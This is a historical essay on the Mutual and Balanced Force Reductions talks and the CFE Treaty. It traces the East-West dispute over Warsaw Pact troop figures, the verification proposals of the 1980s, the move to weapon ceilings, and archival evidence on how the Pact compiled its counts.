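The draft did include more verification than the East had ever accepted. According to the American options paper that Hill sent to the White House that August, it provided for some form of on-site inspection, permanent entry and exit points with observers, regular exchanges of information and a joint commission. Governments could also invite observers to watch the withdrawal of "the most substantial contingents".

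However, all but one of these measures would start only after the cuts were complete. This followed from the Eastern view that only the end point mattered. NATO would therefore have to finish its own reductions before it could use inspections to check whether the Pact had made its larger ones.

According to Nauta, the two drafts set the same ceilings, put American and Soviet withdrawals first, and provided for checkpoints and annual inspections. They also barred both sides from moving withdrawn troops to places where they would threaten countries on the flanks. The two sides still disagreed over the data, weapons, national limits and the extent of verification.

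The East made a further concession on 25 October 1983, agreeing to give the size, nationality, designation and location of the main contingents it would withdraw and to let observers watch them leave on a predictable schedule. *NSC Meeting on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR)* (Kimmitt, 1984), a set of papers for Reagan's advisers, describes the move as unexpected. The concession would have made it easier to check the withdrawals, but not the number of men who stayed behind.

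### The American options of August 1983

By then the American government was reconsidering its insistence on agreed data. In May 1983 Reagan had authorized a private approach to Moscow. American officials told the Soviet side in June that they could be flexible about the timing of a data agreement if the East accepted the whole Western verification package and large, unequal cuts. In July the Soviet side replied that these preconditions would prolong the deadlock, but left room for more verification than the Eastern draft contained.

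The West Germans were impatient for a new proposal. NATO was about to deploy American intermediate-range missiles in their country, and Helmut Kohl's government, which had succeeded Schmidt's, wanted to show it was serious about arms control. In Washington, some members of Congress again wanted to limit the number of American troops in Europe. Hill's paper set out three possible responses, which differed mainly in when the two sides would have to agree on the data.

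**Agreement before signature.** NATO could keep its existing position and offer movement on other subjects, such as weapons. The paper called the position coherent and warned that changing it would weaken the demand for unequal, verifiable cuts. It also warned that even a partial agreement would make Western defence budgets harder to maintain. But it expected that keeping the position would prolong the deadlock, and admitted that the movement on other subjects would be cosmetic. Some allies might conclude that the United States did not want an agreement. After ten years without results, the talks might also no longer help the administration resist pressure in Congress for troop cuts, which had been one of their original purposes.

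**Agreement after signature but before any cuts.** The two sides would sign a treaty, inspect a random sample of each other's units, and begin withdrawals only if the inspections led to agreed figures. The drafters expected the inspections to produce useful evidence but not proof. They thought the prospect of inspection might lead the East to accept the Western data, or to quietly send men home to "bring reality into line with its claims".

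Either outcome would have given NATO what it wanted, and no American soldier would have left in the meantime. But the East had little reason to agree. The drafters expected it to dismiss the plan as an intrusive attempt to prove the Western figures. Journalists and allied governments would see that NATO still refused to make cuts without agreed data.

**Agreement on data after the first American and Soviet cuts.** Morton Abramowitz, the chief American negotiator, proposed that 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers leave first. Both sides would then promise not to increase their forces for a limited time while they resolved the data dispute. Reductions to the common ceilings would follow within three years. Both sides would agree on the whole plan, including verification, before any soldiers left.

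This was the only one of the three that the public would recognize as a real change, and NATO could ask for better verification in return. The main objection was that the data talks might fail after the Americans had gone. The United States would then have withdrawn 13,000 men and might find it politically impossible to send them back. Congress and the European allies might also press for more cuts before NATO had an adequate way to check them.

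The West German and British plans both followed this last approach. The West Germans wanted a verified but informal promise from all direct participants not to increase their forces after the first withdrawals. NATO would make no further cuts until inspections and exchanges of information had produced agreed figures.

The British would have preferred to keep the Western position unchanged. Their compromise was to make larger first cuts, of 25,000 American and 60,000 Soviet troops, which they thought worthwhile even if later negotiations failed. They would then use Western data to set limits on the remaining American and Soviet forces.

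The 1980 figures suggest how the British plan might have worked. A withdrawal of 60,000 men would have left 415,000 Soviet ground troops by Western count, and that number would have become the limit. By Eastern count only 363,000 would have remained, so the Soviet Union could have accepted the limit while being 52,000 men below it. NATO would have had a limit that matched its own estimates. The drawback for the Soviet government would have been mostly political, since it would have had to sign a treaty containing a Western estimate it had disputed for years.

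In October Reagan ordered another review, and he did not choose a new position that autumn. His advisers were due to discuss the results on 13 January 1984. By then the West Germans, Dutch, Canadians and Scandinavians considered the United States and Britain too rigid, according to an American delegation assessment quoted in Kimmitt's papers. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War*, a catalogue entry for minutes that probably record the January meeting, quotes Reagan as finding "sufficient movement from the Soviets to warrant a response".

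### What inspectors could find out

Putting off the data agreement made sense only if NATO could learn more once a treaty was in force. According to the verification annex to Hill's paper, the associated measures were likely to improve American monitoring only modestly, and to help more with withdrawals than with ceilings.

With the measures in place, American intelligence expected to judge with high confidence whether large Soviet units had left and roughly how many men had gone with them. It would have only moderate confidence about East European units, which would disband at home, and even that depended on their equipment being removed, stored or scrapped. It would have low confidence about East European soldiers outside regular units.

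Inspectors could confirm how Pact units were organized, which would improve the assumptions behind the manpower estimates. They would be most useful for rear services, parts of which were "invisible or at best vaguely defined" to Western analysts. The risk of an inspection might also discourage small violations.

But according to the annex, inspections could not replace estimates with a direct count. Even to attempt one, inspectors would have needed more access than either side would allow. NATO governments would have had to open their own barracks on the same terms.

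The authors rated the exchange of information as potentially the most important measure. Each year the East would have to report the organization and strength of its forces down to small units. Analysts could then use satellites and inspectors to check particular claims, and NATO would have a written statement to challenge. The East had been refusing to provide very similar detailed data since the late 1970s.

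The paper also warned against signing a treaty with complicated and untested verification rules before both sides understood exactly what the rules meant. It cited the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, an American–Soviet agreement on underground nuclear tests, as an example.

### Counting only combat units, 1984

The Soviet Union suspended the Vienna talks for a time after the American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. They had resumed by 19 April 1984, when NATO proposed that the two sides begin by exchanging figures only for combat units and the units that directly supported them. A White House statement of 24 May, in the Reagan Library (1984), described these as the "most highly structured and visible forces", on which Eastern and Western figures were already closest.

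Lellouche and Paolini present this as removing the data obstacle, but NATO still required agreed figures before any cuts. The Christian Science Monitor's *One of three sets of East-West arms talks takes a step forward* reported at the time that NATO would accept figures within a range, which would let Moscow retreat from its official totals without losing face. The Soviet Union would then withdraw 30,000 combat and combat support troops and the United States 13,000, at least 90 per cent of them in whole units. West Germany had wanted to set the data aside entirely for the time being, while Britain and the United States were more cautious.

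The narrower count suited what Western intelligence could observe. It postponed the argument over clerks, storemen and construction troops, many of whom served in the rear units that analysts understood least. It was also closer to the Soviet request of the mid-1970s to count only combat and combat-related forces.

Narrowing the count did not remove every source of disagreement. Part of the gap in the Soviet figures might have come from Western assumptions about how fully the divisions were manned, and those divisions were still counted. Accepting figures within a range would have helped, since a difference of a few percentage points in manning would not have had to prevent an agreement. But a wider range would have made the figures less useful for checking compliance later.

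The East showed no interest. In July Richard Luce, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the East's response had been "disappointingly negative", though he stressed that NATO was willing to discuss the terms (Hansard, 1984). In September Reagan complained that the Eastern delegations had refused to discuss the proposal in detail (Reagan Library, 1984).

### The offer of December 1985

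On 14 February 1985 the East proposed a limited agreement instead. The United States and the Soviet Union would make modest withdrawals, and both alliances would then promise not to increase their forces for a fixed period. Luce thought this repackaged parts of the East's 1983 proposals (Hansard 1985). Nauta points out that the West had first suggested a small, separate American and Soviet cut in 1979. It dropped the idea after the East objected that nothing bound the two sides to further reductions.

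Kohl and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to accept the Eastern framework and ask for strong verification in return. Reagan agreed in principle, but with obvious reluctance, in a letter to both of them dated 29 October 1985 (Reagan 1985, *Cold War*). He wanted the allies to make clear that they had only "temporarily deferred" an agreement on data. He also feared that giving way in Vienna would complicate the nuclear arms talks in Geneva.

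The allies' plan called for withdrawing 13,000 American troops, and Reagan objected that this was more than a token cut. His military advisers said that losing so many troops and then freezing the number that remained would weaken the forces they needed for new missiles, reconnaissance and command systems. He also worried that if Soviet troops gathered just outside the reduction area in a crisis, NATO might have to break the limits first to bring in reinforcements.

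NATO presented the new proposal on 5 December 1985. Lellouche and Paolini give its terms, including details that NATO added in January.

- The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500 within a year, 90 per cent of them in units.
- The two sides would then exchange figures for their remaining forces, down to the level of the battalion.
- Neither alliance would increase its forces in the area for three years.
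- Each year there would be 30 on-site inspections, and permanent posts would count troops moving in and out.
- Each side would give notice of ground troops moving towards the reduction area from outside.

In his statement that day, Reagan said the cuts reflected the ratio of American to Soviet troops in the area (Reagan Library, 1985). On the Western figures for 1980, each country would have withdrawn about 2.4 per cent of its ground forces there. The Soviet withdrawal would have been less than a quarter of the disputed 52,000 Soviet troops.

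NATO had given up its long-standing demands that the two sides agree on data before signature and that the East commit itself immediately to all the steps towards equal ceilings. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that prior agreement on data had been "the principal stumbling block" for many years (Hansard, 1985).

NATO still wanted data, however. Within about a year of a treaty taking effect, the East would have had to provide figures for battalions, units much smaller than the divisions whose strength it had already refused to disclose. NATO now called this verification, but it was asking for more detail than before. This time the East would provide them after Soviet troops had begun to leave, and inspectors could check the figures on the spot.

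Dean had long favoured settling the dispute by inspecting a sample of Pact units chosen by the West. But he wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that the inspections NATO wanted seemed excessive in number and duration for that purpose. A simple calculation gives him some support. Suppose that Western analysts had overestimated the units' strength by about 17 per cent on average, enough to explain the whole gap in ground troops in 1980, and that the error for individual units varied from this average by about 10 percentage points. If inspectors counted the men in 30 units chosen at random, the average error they found would usually be within 4 points of the true one. With ten units it would usually be within about 6 points, still close enough to show that the Western estimate was too high.

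The calculation assumes that inspectors could count the men, which American intelligence doubted. A sample from an Eastern list would also miss any units left off it. NATO wanted inspections both to settle the old dispute and to check for three years that nobody was adding troops.

### The Eastern reply of February 1986

The first signs were encouraging. On 15 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since the previous March, spoke in favour of "reasonable" verification and said the outline of an agreement in Vienna was emerging. The Eastern draft of 20 February came very close to NATO's on troop numbers. It called for the withdrawal of 11,500 Soviet soldiers, as NATO had proposed, and 6,500 Americans, compared with NATO's figure of 5,000.

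The two sides were much further apart on verification. According to Lellouche and Paolini, the East remained vague about exchanging information and refused to specify how its units were organized or where they were. It would accept only three or four permanent posts for counting troops. Soviet units on regular rotation into East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia would not have to pass through them, nor would reservists on their way to exercises.

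The exemption for rotating units would have made the posts much less useful, because NATO needed to compare the number of soldiers arriving with the number leaving. If Soviet replacements could enter without passing observers, the Soviet Union could bring in more men than it sent home.

The Soviet delegation called the Western demands exorbitant and unrelated to the real purpose of the talks. It would consider stricter verification only if the first cuts included weapons as well as soldiers, but NATO wanted to leave weapons for later.

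The complaint about proportion was partly justified. NATO was asking for battalion-level data and 30 inspections a year in an agreement that would remove 5,000 American soldiers, which was far too much for the withdrawal alone. But most of the verification was for the freeze, which covered about a million Pact troops and whose starting level NATO had just agreed to leave open. Reagan had said in December that verification was especially important because there would be no prior agreement on numbers.

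Secrecy was probably a stronger motive. Eastern representatives had argued that figures such as the peacetime strength of Soviet divisions in East Germany would reveal how ready those divisions were for war. Dean suspected they might be less ready than Western intelligence believed. If so, accurate figures would have supported the Eastern side in the data dispute but also exposed a military weakness. The Soviet government had the same reason to refuse inspections as to refuse detailed data.

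The American government was more critical. On 20 March the White House called the Eastern verification terms "utterly inadequate" (Reagan Library (1986)). On 15 May it complained that the East had returned to ideas two or three years old after NATO had conceded the point that supposedly blocked an agreement (Reagan Library (1986)). Gorbachev had again promised dependable verification in April, including on-site inspection, but the Eastern position in Vienna did not change. On 3 July the Soviet news agency TASS said that the talks could progress only if the West modified its position. The same day, the White House called for "a significant move by the Warsaw Pact" (Reagan Library (1986)).

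## The end of the talks and the move to counting weapons, 1986–1992

By the summer of 1986 the Soviet government was promoting a different negotiation. In his April speech Gorbachev called for large cuts in land and tactical air forces "from the Atlantic to the Urals". The Warsaw Pact turned this into a plan at Budapest on 11 June. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the plan called for each alliance to cut up to 150,000 troops within two years and about 500,000, a quarter of its forces, by the early 1990s.

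The plan still relied on troop counts and equal cuts, but it covered a much larger area. Soviet divisions leaving East Germany would have had to move beyond the Urals, not just across the Soviet border, to escape the limits. The area also included Hungary and Italy, whose status had held up the preparatory talks in 1973, and would include France if the French agreed to attend.

### Leaving the Vienna format

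The Pact offered to enlarge the existing talks, create a new forum, or use the 35-nation Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which the Soviet Union had sought since the 1950s. In December 1986 NATO's foreign ministers proposed a new negotiation between members of the two alliances.

France was the main difficulty on the Western side. American diplomats described the dispute at a congressional hearing in February 1989, recorded in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1989). The French opposed another negotiation between blocs like the Vienna talks, while the Americans wanted one in which neutral countries had no say. In June 1987 the allies compromised, agreeing that the 23 members of NATO and the Pact would negotiate on their own, but formally within the CSCE framework. The other twelve CSCE states would receive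 regular reports but have no veto.

Two changes in Soviet policy made the new talks more promising. In September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement on giving notice of military exercises that also gave it no right to refuse on-site inspections. According to a history of the later weapons treaty hosted by FAS, this was the first multinational agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections on its own territory.

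Gorbachev also conceded that the side with more forces should make the larger cuts, as NATO had argued since 1973. In a letter of November 1987 to a group of Western arms control advocates, printed in FAS's *Arms Control in Europe*, he favoured "reducing accordingly the arms of the power that is in the lead". In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men on its own, and withdraw 50,000 of them from Eastern Europe. That withdrawal was more than four times the 11,500 men in the last Vienna proposals, and it required no agreed baseline because the Soviet Union asked for nothing in return.

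The 23 states initialled the mandate for their new negotiation on 10 January 1989. The old talks had continued alongside the preparations without progress, and on 2 February 1989 the participants formally ended them by mutual agreement. Lord Glenarthur, a British Foreign Office minister, regretted the lack of an agreement but told the House of Lords that the talks had been a "first exploration" of conventional arms control (Hansard, 1989).

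Stephen Ledogar, the last American representative at the talks, was less charitable. He told the congressional hearing that concentrating on a small central zone had been "almost a design fault", and that France's absence had been an obstacle. Both were real defects, but they mostly affected the Western total and what would happen to withdrawn troops, and neither explains why the two sides disagreed by 150,000 men about the Pact's forces.

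### The rival figures of 1988 and 1989

In March 1988 the Pact proposed that the alliances officially exchange data on their forces in Europe. At a meeting in Warsaw on 15 July, its defence ministers discussed what to publish. According to a summary from an American university archive (RRCHNM, *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*), the Soviet minister, Dmitri Yazov, insisted that the figures be exact. He said Western intelligence knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact published lower figures, he argued, the West would accuse it of lying, and if it published higher ones, inspectors would find out.

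Yazov had a practical reason to want accurate numbers, which makes his remarks more credible than a public promise of openness. But the ministers also wanted to prepare their propaganda before releasing anything, and they could still choose which forces to compare even if the numbers were accurate.

NATO published first, releasing a 28-page booklet, *Conventional Forces in Europe: The Facts*, on 25 November 1988 and challenging the Pact to respond. According to *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* in the Los Angeles Times, the figures for the Pact came from pooled allied intelligence estimates. The booklet left out navies and land weapons in storage.

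On 30 January 1989, three days before the Vienna talks closed, the Pact answered with its first detailed figures for both alliances. The United Nations (1989) circulated them with a letter from Bulgaria's representative. The figures covered forces from the Atlantic to the Urals as of 1 July 1988.

| | Pact forces, Pact figures | Pact forces, NATO figures | NATO forces, Pact figures | NATO forces, NATO figures |
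|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,090,000 | 3,660,200 | 2,213,593 |
| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 16,424 |
| Combat aircraft | 7,876 | 8,250 | 7,130 | 3,977 |
| Helicopters | 2,785 | 3,700 | 5,270 | 2,419 |

The Pact concluded that there was "rough parity". For manpower, this conclusion depended on counting sailors, of whom NATO had 685,000 and the Pact 338,000. Without the navies, the Pact had about 260,000 more men than NATO by its own figures.

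The two personnel counts are hard to compare because NATO had also left out air forces. Subtracting navies and air forces from the Pact's total leaves 2.81 million men, about 280,000 fewer than NATO's estimate, so the old kind of discrepancy remained. Some of it may have come from military construction troops, whom the Pact excluded because they carried no weapons and had no military training in peacetime. The East had now put in writing at least part of the counting rule that Resor had asked for in 1976.

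The release could not settle the Vienna dispute because it gave a total for each country but did not show how many of the 2,458,000 Soviet personnel were in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

The Pact declared 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO had estimated. It included light tanks and tanks in depots, while NATO counted only main battle tanks outside storage. Applying the Pact's broader rule to NATO's tanks nearly doubled NATO's total. The Pact also counted artillery more broadly, including guns from 75 millimetres upwards, while NATO included only those from 100 millimetres, according to *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* in the Los Angeles Times.

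American officials rejected the claim of parity and accused the Pact of choosing its categories to hide its superiority. But they welcomed the release of the figures, and a State Department official noted that even these showed an Eastern lead in tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers. *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that he called this lead only a little smaller than the one NATO had found. The lead in tanks was about 29,000 by the Pact's count and 35,000 by NATO's. The Pact had publicly conceded the imbalance that NATO most wanted to correct, though it had never conceded an imbalance in soldiers during the Vienna talks.

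Both sides also wanted to avoid another long argument about the starting point. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had said on 18 January that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", and warned that disputes over methods of counting troops could hold up the new talks. The Pact's defence ministers said they did not intend all their published figures as starting points for negotiation. A senior European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that NATO now cared less about a baseline than about agreeing on limits and ways to verify them.

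In 1989 Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the alliances would have to agree on "common definitions and counting rules" (Hansard, 1989). Later that year *We Say/They Say*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, still described the difference between the two alliances' counts as a major obstacle to discussing cuts, although both had already proposed specific ceilings.

### Five kinds of weapon

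The new negotiation on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989. Its mandate called for removing the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. NATO therefore proposed to limit the weapons an army needs to seize and hold territory, beginning with tanks, artillery and armoured combat vehicles.

NATO did not propose an overall ceiling on manpower. In written answers to Congress in April 1989, Ledogar explained that experience in the earlier talks had shown troop reductions to be complex and "an almost impossible verification challenge". He expected troop numbers to fall anyway as armies gave up their equipment.

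The East accepted parity in weapons but at first also wanted a limit on soldiers. In May it proposed capping each alliance at 1.35 million troops. President George Bush responded a few days later by adding combat aircraft and helicopters to NATO's plan. He also proposed limiting the United States and the Soviet Union to about 275,000 troops each on foreign soil in Europe. This limit was much narrower than the common ceilings of the earlier talks because it left out every European army at home.

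Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. East Germany had ceased to exist the month before. The treaty set ceilings for each group of states.

| Weapon | Ceiling for each group |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

No country could have more than about a third of the total in any category. Lower limits for particular zones prevented either group from massing all its permitted weapons in one place.

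The size of the cuts still depended on the starting figures. On the figures of 1988 and 1989, the Pact would have had to give up 31,500 tanks by NATO's count and 39,470 by its own. The 7,970 disputed tanks were 20 per cent of the larger cut, whereas the disputed soldiers in the earlier talks had been 60 per cent of the cut NATO wanted. The larger tank figure came from the Pact itself, so NATO had no reason to suspect the Pact of under-declaring its tanks to avoid part of the cut.

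### How declarations and inspections worked together

For most of the earlier talks, NATO had wanted agreed data before signing. The CFE negotiators agreed on definitions first and left the formal exchange of data until signature, as William Waldegrave of the British Foreign Office told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Governments then had 90 days to correct their figures, and a joint consultative group met in Vienna to discuss ambiguities.

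The declarations gave inspectors something specific to check. Inspectors could visit the units a state declared as "objects of verification" and, through separate challenge inspections, look for weapons elsewhere. The number of declared units also determined how many inspections the state had to accept.

Suppose a government declares ten regiments at named bases, with 40 tanks in each. Inspectors who find 60 tanks at one base know the declaration is wrong. The government could leave an eleventh regiment off the list and face fewer inspections, but a challenge inspection might find 40 undeclared tanks. Such inspections would have worked far less well for counting soldiers.

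The system did not prevent disputes over data, and one began as soon as the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union declared far fewer weapons west of the Urals than Western governments had expected, and those governments suspected that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing.

Most of the difference arose because the Soviet Union had moved 57,300 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, before signing. A second part of the treaty history hosted by FAS reproduces the figures for Soviet holdings and transfers that Shevardnadze had sent the American secretary of state, James Baker, in October. According to these figures, the number of Soviet tanks in the area fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 in November 1990. The July 1988 figure matches the one the Pact had published in January 1989.

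By January 1991 American intelligence had reduced the suspected discrepancy to 2,000 to 3,000 items, and the United States acknowledged that it had overestimated the Soviet forces remaining in the area. Narrowing the discrepancy took about two months, whereas the dispute over soldiers had lasted nearly thirteen years. The work was easier because analysts were counting large objects and had a detailed Soviet account of what had moved.

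The other dispute was about a counting rule. The Soviet military had transferred three motorized rifle divisions to the navy, whose forces the treaty did not cover, and claimed that the divisions' weapons no longer counted. The West insisted that tanks on land in Europe counted even if they belonged to the navy. The two sides had reversed their positions from the dispute over soldiers, with the Soviet generals now arguing that the uniform determined what counted.

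Yazov refused to give way when James Woolsey, the American negotiator, visited Moscow in December 1990. Woolsey told him the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted updated data that kept the exemption. Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

The two governments reached a settlement in June. The divisions stayed in the navy, but their weapons counted towards the Soviet ceilings, and the Soviet Union promised to remove an equal number elsewhere. To offset the weapons of the naval and coastal forces and certain vehicles guarding nuclear missiles, it would destroy or convert 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 1,725 armoured vehicles. The naval units remained exempt from routine inspections but not from challenge inspections. The Soviet Union also pledged to destroy or convert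 at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved beyond the Urals, and to leave enough visible evidence for other countries to confirm this by satellite.

Clear definitions had not stopped a government from looking for a way around them, but they had limited the dispute to particular divisions and weapons. The Soviet side could give up its claim without changing its declared totals, and the other states could see what they were getting in return.

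### The return of personnel limits

Bush's proposed limit on American and Soviet troops abroad did not become part of the treaty. In September 1990 Baker said that events had overtaken it, since Soviet troops were already withdrawing and Germany was about to unite. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe in 1989, and this time the Soviet army had not intervened.

German unification created a new reason to limit soldiers. East and West Germany together had about 668,000 military personnel by the Pact's figures for 1988, and the united country would have the largest national army in Central Europe. Chancellor Kohl promised to reduce its forces to 370,000, 45 per cent below the 1988 total, within three to four years of the CFE Treaty's entry into force.

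The East had sought this kind of national ceiling in Vienna. Kohl could accept it in 1990 because he was offering it himself as part of a settlement that united his country. The promise also reassured neighbours who remembered two world wars. His government recorded it in a declaration accompanying the CFE Treaty. Other signatories then declared themselves willing to negotiate limits on their own personnel, so that Germany would not remain the only country with a ceiling.

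Talks on these limits, known as CFE 1A, began on 26 November 1990, a week after the treaty was signed. Twenty-nine states signed the resulting agreement at Helsinki in July 1992. Each state named a limit for its own military personnel between the Atlantic and the Urals. The agreement was a political commitment, separate from the weapons treaty.

A state could set its limit at a level it already planned to reach, or above the number of soldiers it had, so a limit did not necessarily require any reduction. The limits also did not have to make the two alliances equal, so governments could choose their numbers without first agreeing on the existing size of each other's armies. Both features made the agreement easier to accept.

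An error in the personnel figures had also become less dangerous. The weapons treaty limited the equipment needed for a large attack, and Soviet forces were leaving the positions from which NATO had expected one. The Pact dissolved its military structure in April 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. When the states declared their personnel limits in 1992, they no longer had to agree on a total for an Eastern alliance, because none existed.

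## What later evidence shows about the figures and the causes of failure

After the Warsaw Pact ended, historians gained access to some of its records and could test the figures it had presented in Vienna. The Pact's own later count suggests that those figures left out more than 100,000 men in the Polish, East German and Czechoslovak armies. Notes of a 1987 Politburo meeting also record an admission that the Soviet side had been deceiving the West about the balance of troops. But it is still unclear how officials compiled the June 1976 declaration, and the gap over Soviet troops remains unexplained.

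### The Pact's own later count

The figures the Pact published in January 1989 could not show how many Soviet soldiers were in Central Europe. They are more useful for the other three armies, which were stationed at home and so were entirely inside the reduction area. The table compares the Pact's totals for these armies with the American estimate for January 1983.

| | American estimate, 1983 (ground and air) | Pact figures, July 1988 (including navies) |
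|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 162,000 | 173,100 |
| Poland | 326,500 | 347,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 204,000 | 199,700 |
| Total | 692,500 | 719,800 |

The Polish and East German navies had perhaps 35,000 men between them. Without those men, the Pact's total is about 685,000, within about 1 per cent of the American estimate.

The East gave much lower figures in Vienna. For 1980 it declared 815,000 ground troops, 423,000 of them Soviet, which leaves 392,000 for the other three armies. It also declared 182,000 air personnel for the whole Pact. Even if none of these had been Soviet, the three armies would have had at most 574,000 men, about 110,000 fewer than the later count without sailors. American analysts thought that nearly 60,000 of the Pact's air personnel in the area were Soviet, which would make the difference closer to 170,000.

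The armies may have grown between 1980 and 1988, but Western estimates suggest they grew by much less than the difference in the figures. Construction troops cannot explain the difference either, because the Pact left them out of the 1989 figures too. Either the East had used a much narrower definition in Vienna, or someone had lowered the totals.

The later figures also came from governments with a stake in the comparison. However, in 1989 the Pact was trying to show that the two alliances were roughly equal, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the size of its own armies.

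### What Soviet leaders said in private

*Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987* (Chernyaev, 1987), taken by Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, record a discussion of whether to admit that the Pact had more troops in central Europe than NATO. One speaker, whom the translated notes do not name, wanted to "close down Vienna somehow" and said that the Soviet side had been "cunning for 13 years" and should now admit it. The speaker added that keeping up the deception would only cause more trouble with the public. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, agreed that the imbalance in armaments should be stated openly.

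Gorbachev then said that if the Soviet Union gave the true number of its troops in Europe, it would have to decide to withdraw them at some point. He thought that the allied governments needed a Soviet military presence but that its size was less important, and he gave 170,000 men as an example of what might remain. By either side's count, the Soviet Union had well over twice that many ground troops in the reduction area in 1980.

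Chernyaev's notes are good evidence that at least some Soviet leaders knew the claim of equality was misleading. An admission that the Pact had more troops than NATO would not by itself prove that the Vienna figures were false, because those figures already gave the Pact a modest lead in ground troops. But the speaker referred to thirteen years of cunning, an unlikely description of a lead that the East had already declared. The notes are a summary, and they do not give a corrected total for the reduction area or show whether officials had invented numbers or chosen a definition that produced the answer they wanted.

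### Evidence for a different definition

Eastern officials used more than one total for the same army among themselves. In November 1987 Yazov told the Pact's defence ministers that the East German army made up 0.9 per cent of the country's population. Kessler (1987), the East German defence minister, reported in *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker* that he had corrected the figure to 1.6 per cent. According to a footnote in the record, Yazov had used the number for the part of the army assigned to the Pact's Joint Forces, and apologized for the mistake.

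In a country of about 16.7 million people, the two percentages correspond to roughly 150,000 and 267,000 men. The Pact's published figure for the following year was 173,100. The higher percentage may have included border troops or other organizations outside the regular army. The exchange shows that two defence ministers on the same side could differ by more than 100,000 men without either inventing a number. It was unrelated to the Vienna talks, however, and does not prove that the East had declared only forces assigned to the alliance.

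A similar distinction might help explain the large gap in the figures for Polish troops. Poland had a separate National Territorial Defence system, which Kramer (2025), in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, describes as designed entirely to protect against nuclear attack from the air. Polish officials could have argued that these soldiers were not combat troops, but it is uncertain whether they left them out of the Vienna figures.

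Soviet leaders also distinguished construction troops from regular troops in internal discussions. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988), the leadership had decided to cut 500,000 regular troops and 100,000 construction troops. Shevardnadze wanted to announce the full 600,000. Gorbachev refused because he expected the West to point out that some were construction troops and dispute whether they counted.

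This was consistent with the Pact's later practice of leaving such troops out of its totals. It suggests the distinction was more than an excuse invented for Western negotiators. But Gorbachev also considered how the number would look when he chose it for public release, as his predecessors may have done in 1976.

### The limits of the archives

Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies at Leeds, studied Eastern policy in the Vienna talks, largely through East German military files. These included delegation notes, papers for the party leadership and records of conversations with Soviet diplomats and Polish officers. He concludes that the Eastern side tried to preserve its military advantages while constraining West Germany, and that these aims shaped its approach to the dispute over the balance.

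These files can show what Eastern governments wanted and how they planned to get it, but they are less likely to contain the calculations behind the Soviet troop total. Kramer notes that Soviet marshals and generals dominated the Pact's military command, although East European governments had considerable influence on political questions. An East German delegate could therefore know the agreed negotiating line well without having seen the personnel records of Soviet divisions stationed in his country.

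The East Germans also destroyed many of their army's files before reunification, according to the foreword to a German defence ministry study published by the Wilson Center. About 25,000 documents on the Pact's operational and strategic war planning survived. War plans would help identify divisions and their tasks, but they would not necessarily record how many cooks and clerks were serving in January 1976.

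Secret documents were not always more accurate than public statements. Bluth cites a 1987 paper on the Pact's military doctrine that counted only combat-ready divisions and independent brigades. It listed 71 divisions and 76 brigades for NATO, against 73 divisions and 16 brigades for the Pact. With an allowance for the smaller size of Pact divisions, these figures gave NATO a superiority of 1.5 to 1. Pact officers, like Western ones, could choose categories that made the other side look stronger.

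Bluth also cites the memoirs of Yuli Kvitsinsky, who he says was second in the Pact's delegation until 1974. If that date is right, Kvitsinsky left two years before the East presented its figures, so he would be a better witness to its early aims than to how it compiled the totals.

### How well NATO's estimates hold up

The close match between the American estimate of 1983 and the Pact's count of 1988 is the best evidence in NATO's favour. For Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, the two differed by only 2 per cent. In 1973 the American agencies considered the East European armies the less certain part of their estimate, yet this is the part later evidence supports.

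The match between the figures does not prove that the method was sound in every detail, because errors in different categories may have cancelled out and the armies may have changed size between the two dates. It is also weak evidence about the earlier estimates, since American analysts had revised their assumptions many times by 1983.

There is no comparable check on the figures for Soviet troops. The gap of 52,000 in 1980 was about as large as the error the analysts thought possible, and they had been badly wrong before. *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977* records that in July 1973 the CIA found at least 70,000 more Soviet ground troops than it had previously estimated.

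Yazov rated Western intelligence much more highly, telling his Pact colleagues in July 1988 that it knew their numbers to within about 10,000 men. If that had been true of the reduction area a decade earlier, Western error could not have explained the gap. But Yazov was arguing for publishing accurate figures, so he had an interest in making detection seem certain. He could only guess what Western analysts knew, and they claimed much less precision. In the record published by RRCHNM, he also said, "We can no longer hide anything," which implies that hiding things had once seemed possible.

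A count of the Soviet troops who left Germany between 1991 and 1994 could not establish how many had been there in 1976 or 1980, because Gorbachev's unilateral withdrawals had already begun to shrink and reorganize the force. It would also leave out Soviet troops in Poland and Czechoslovakia.

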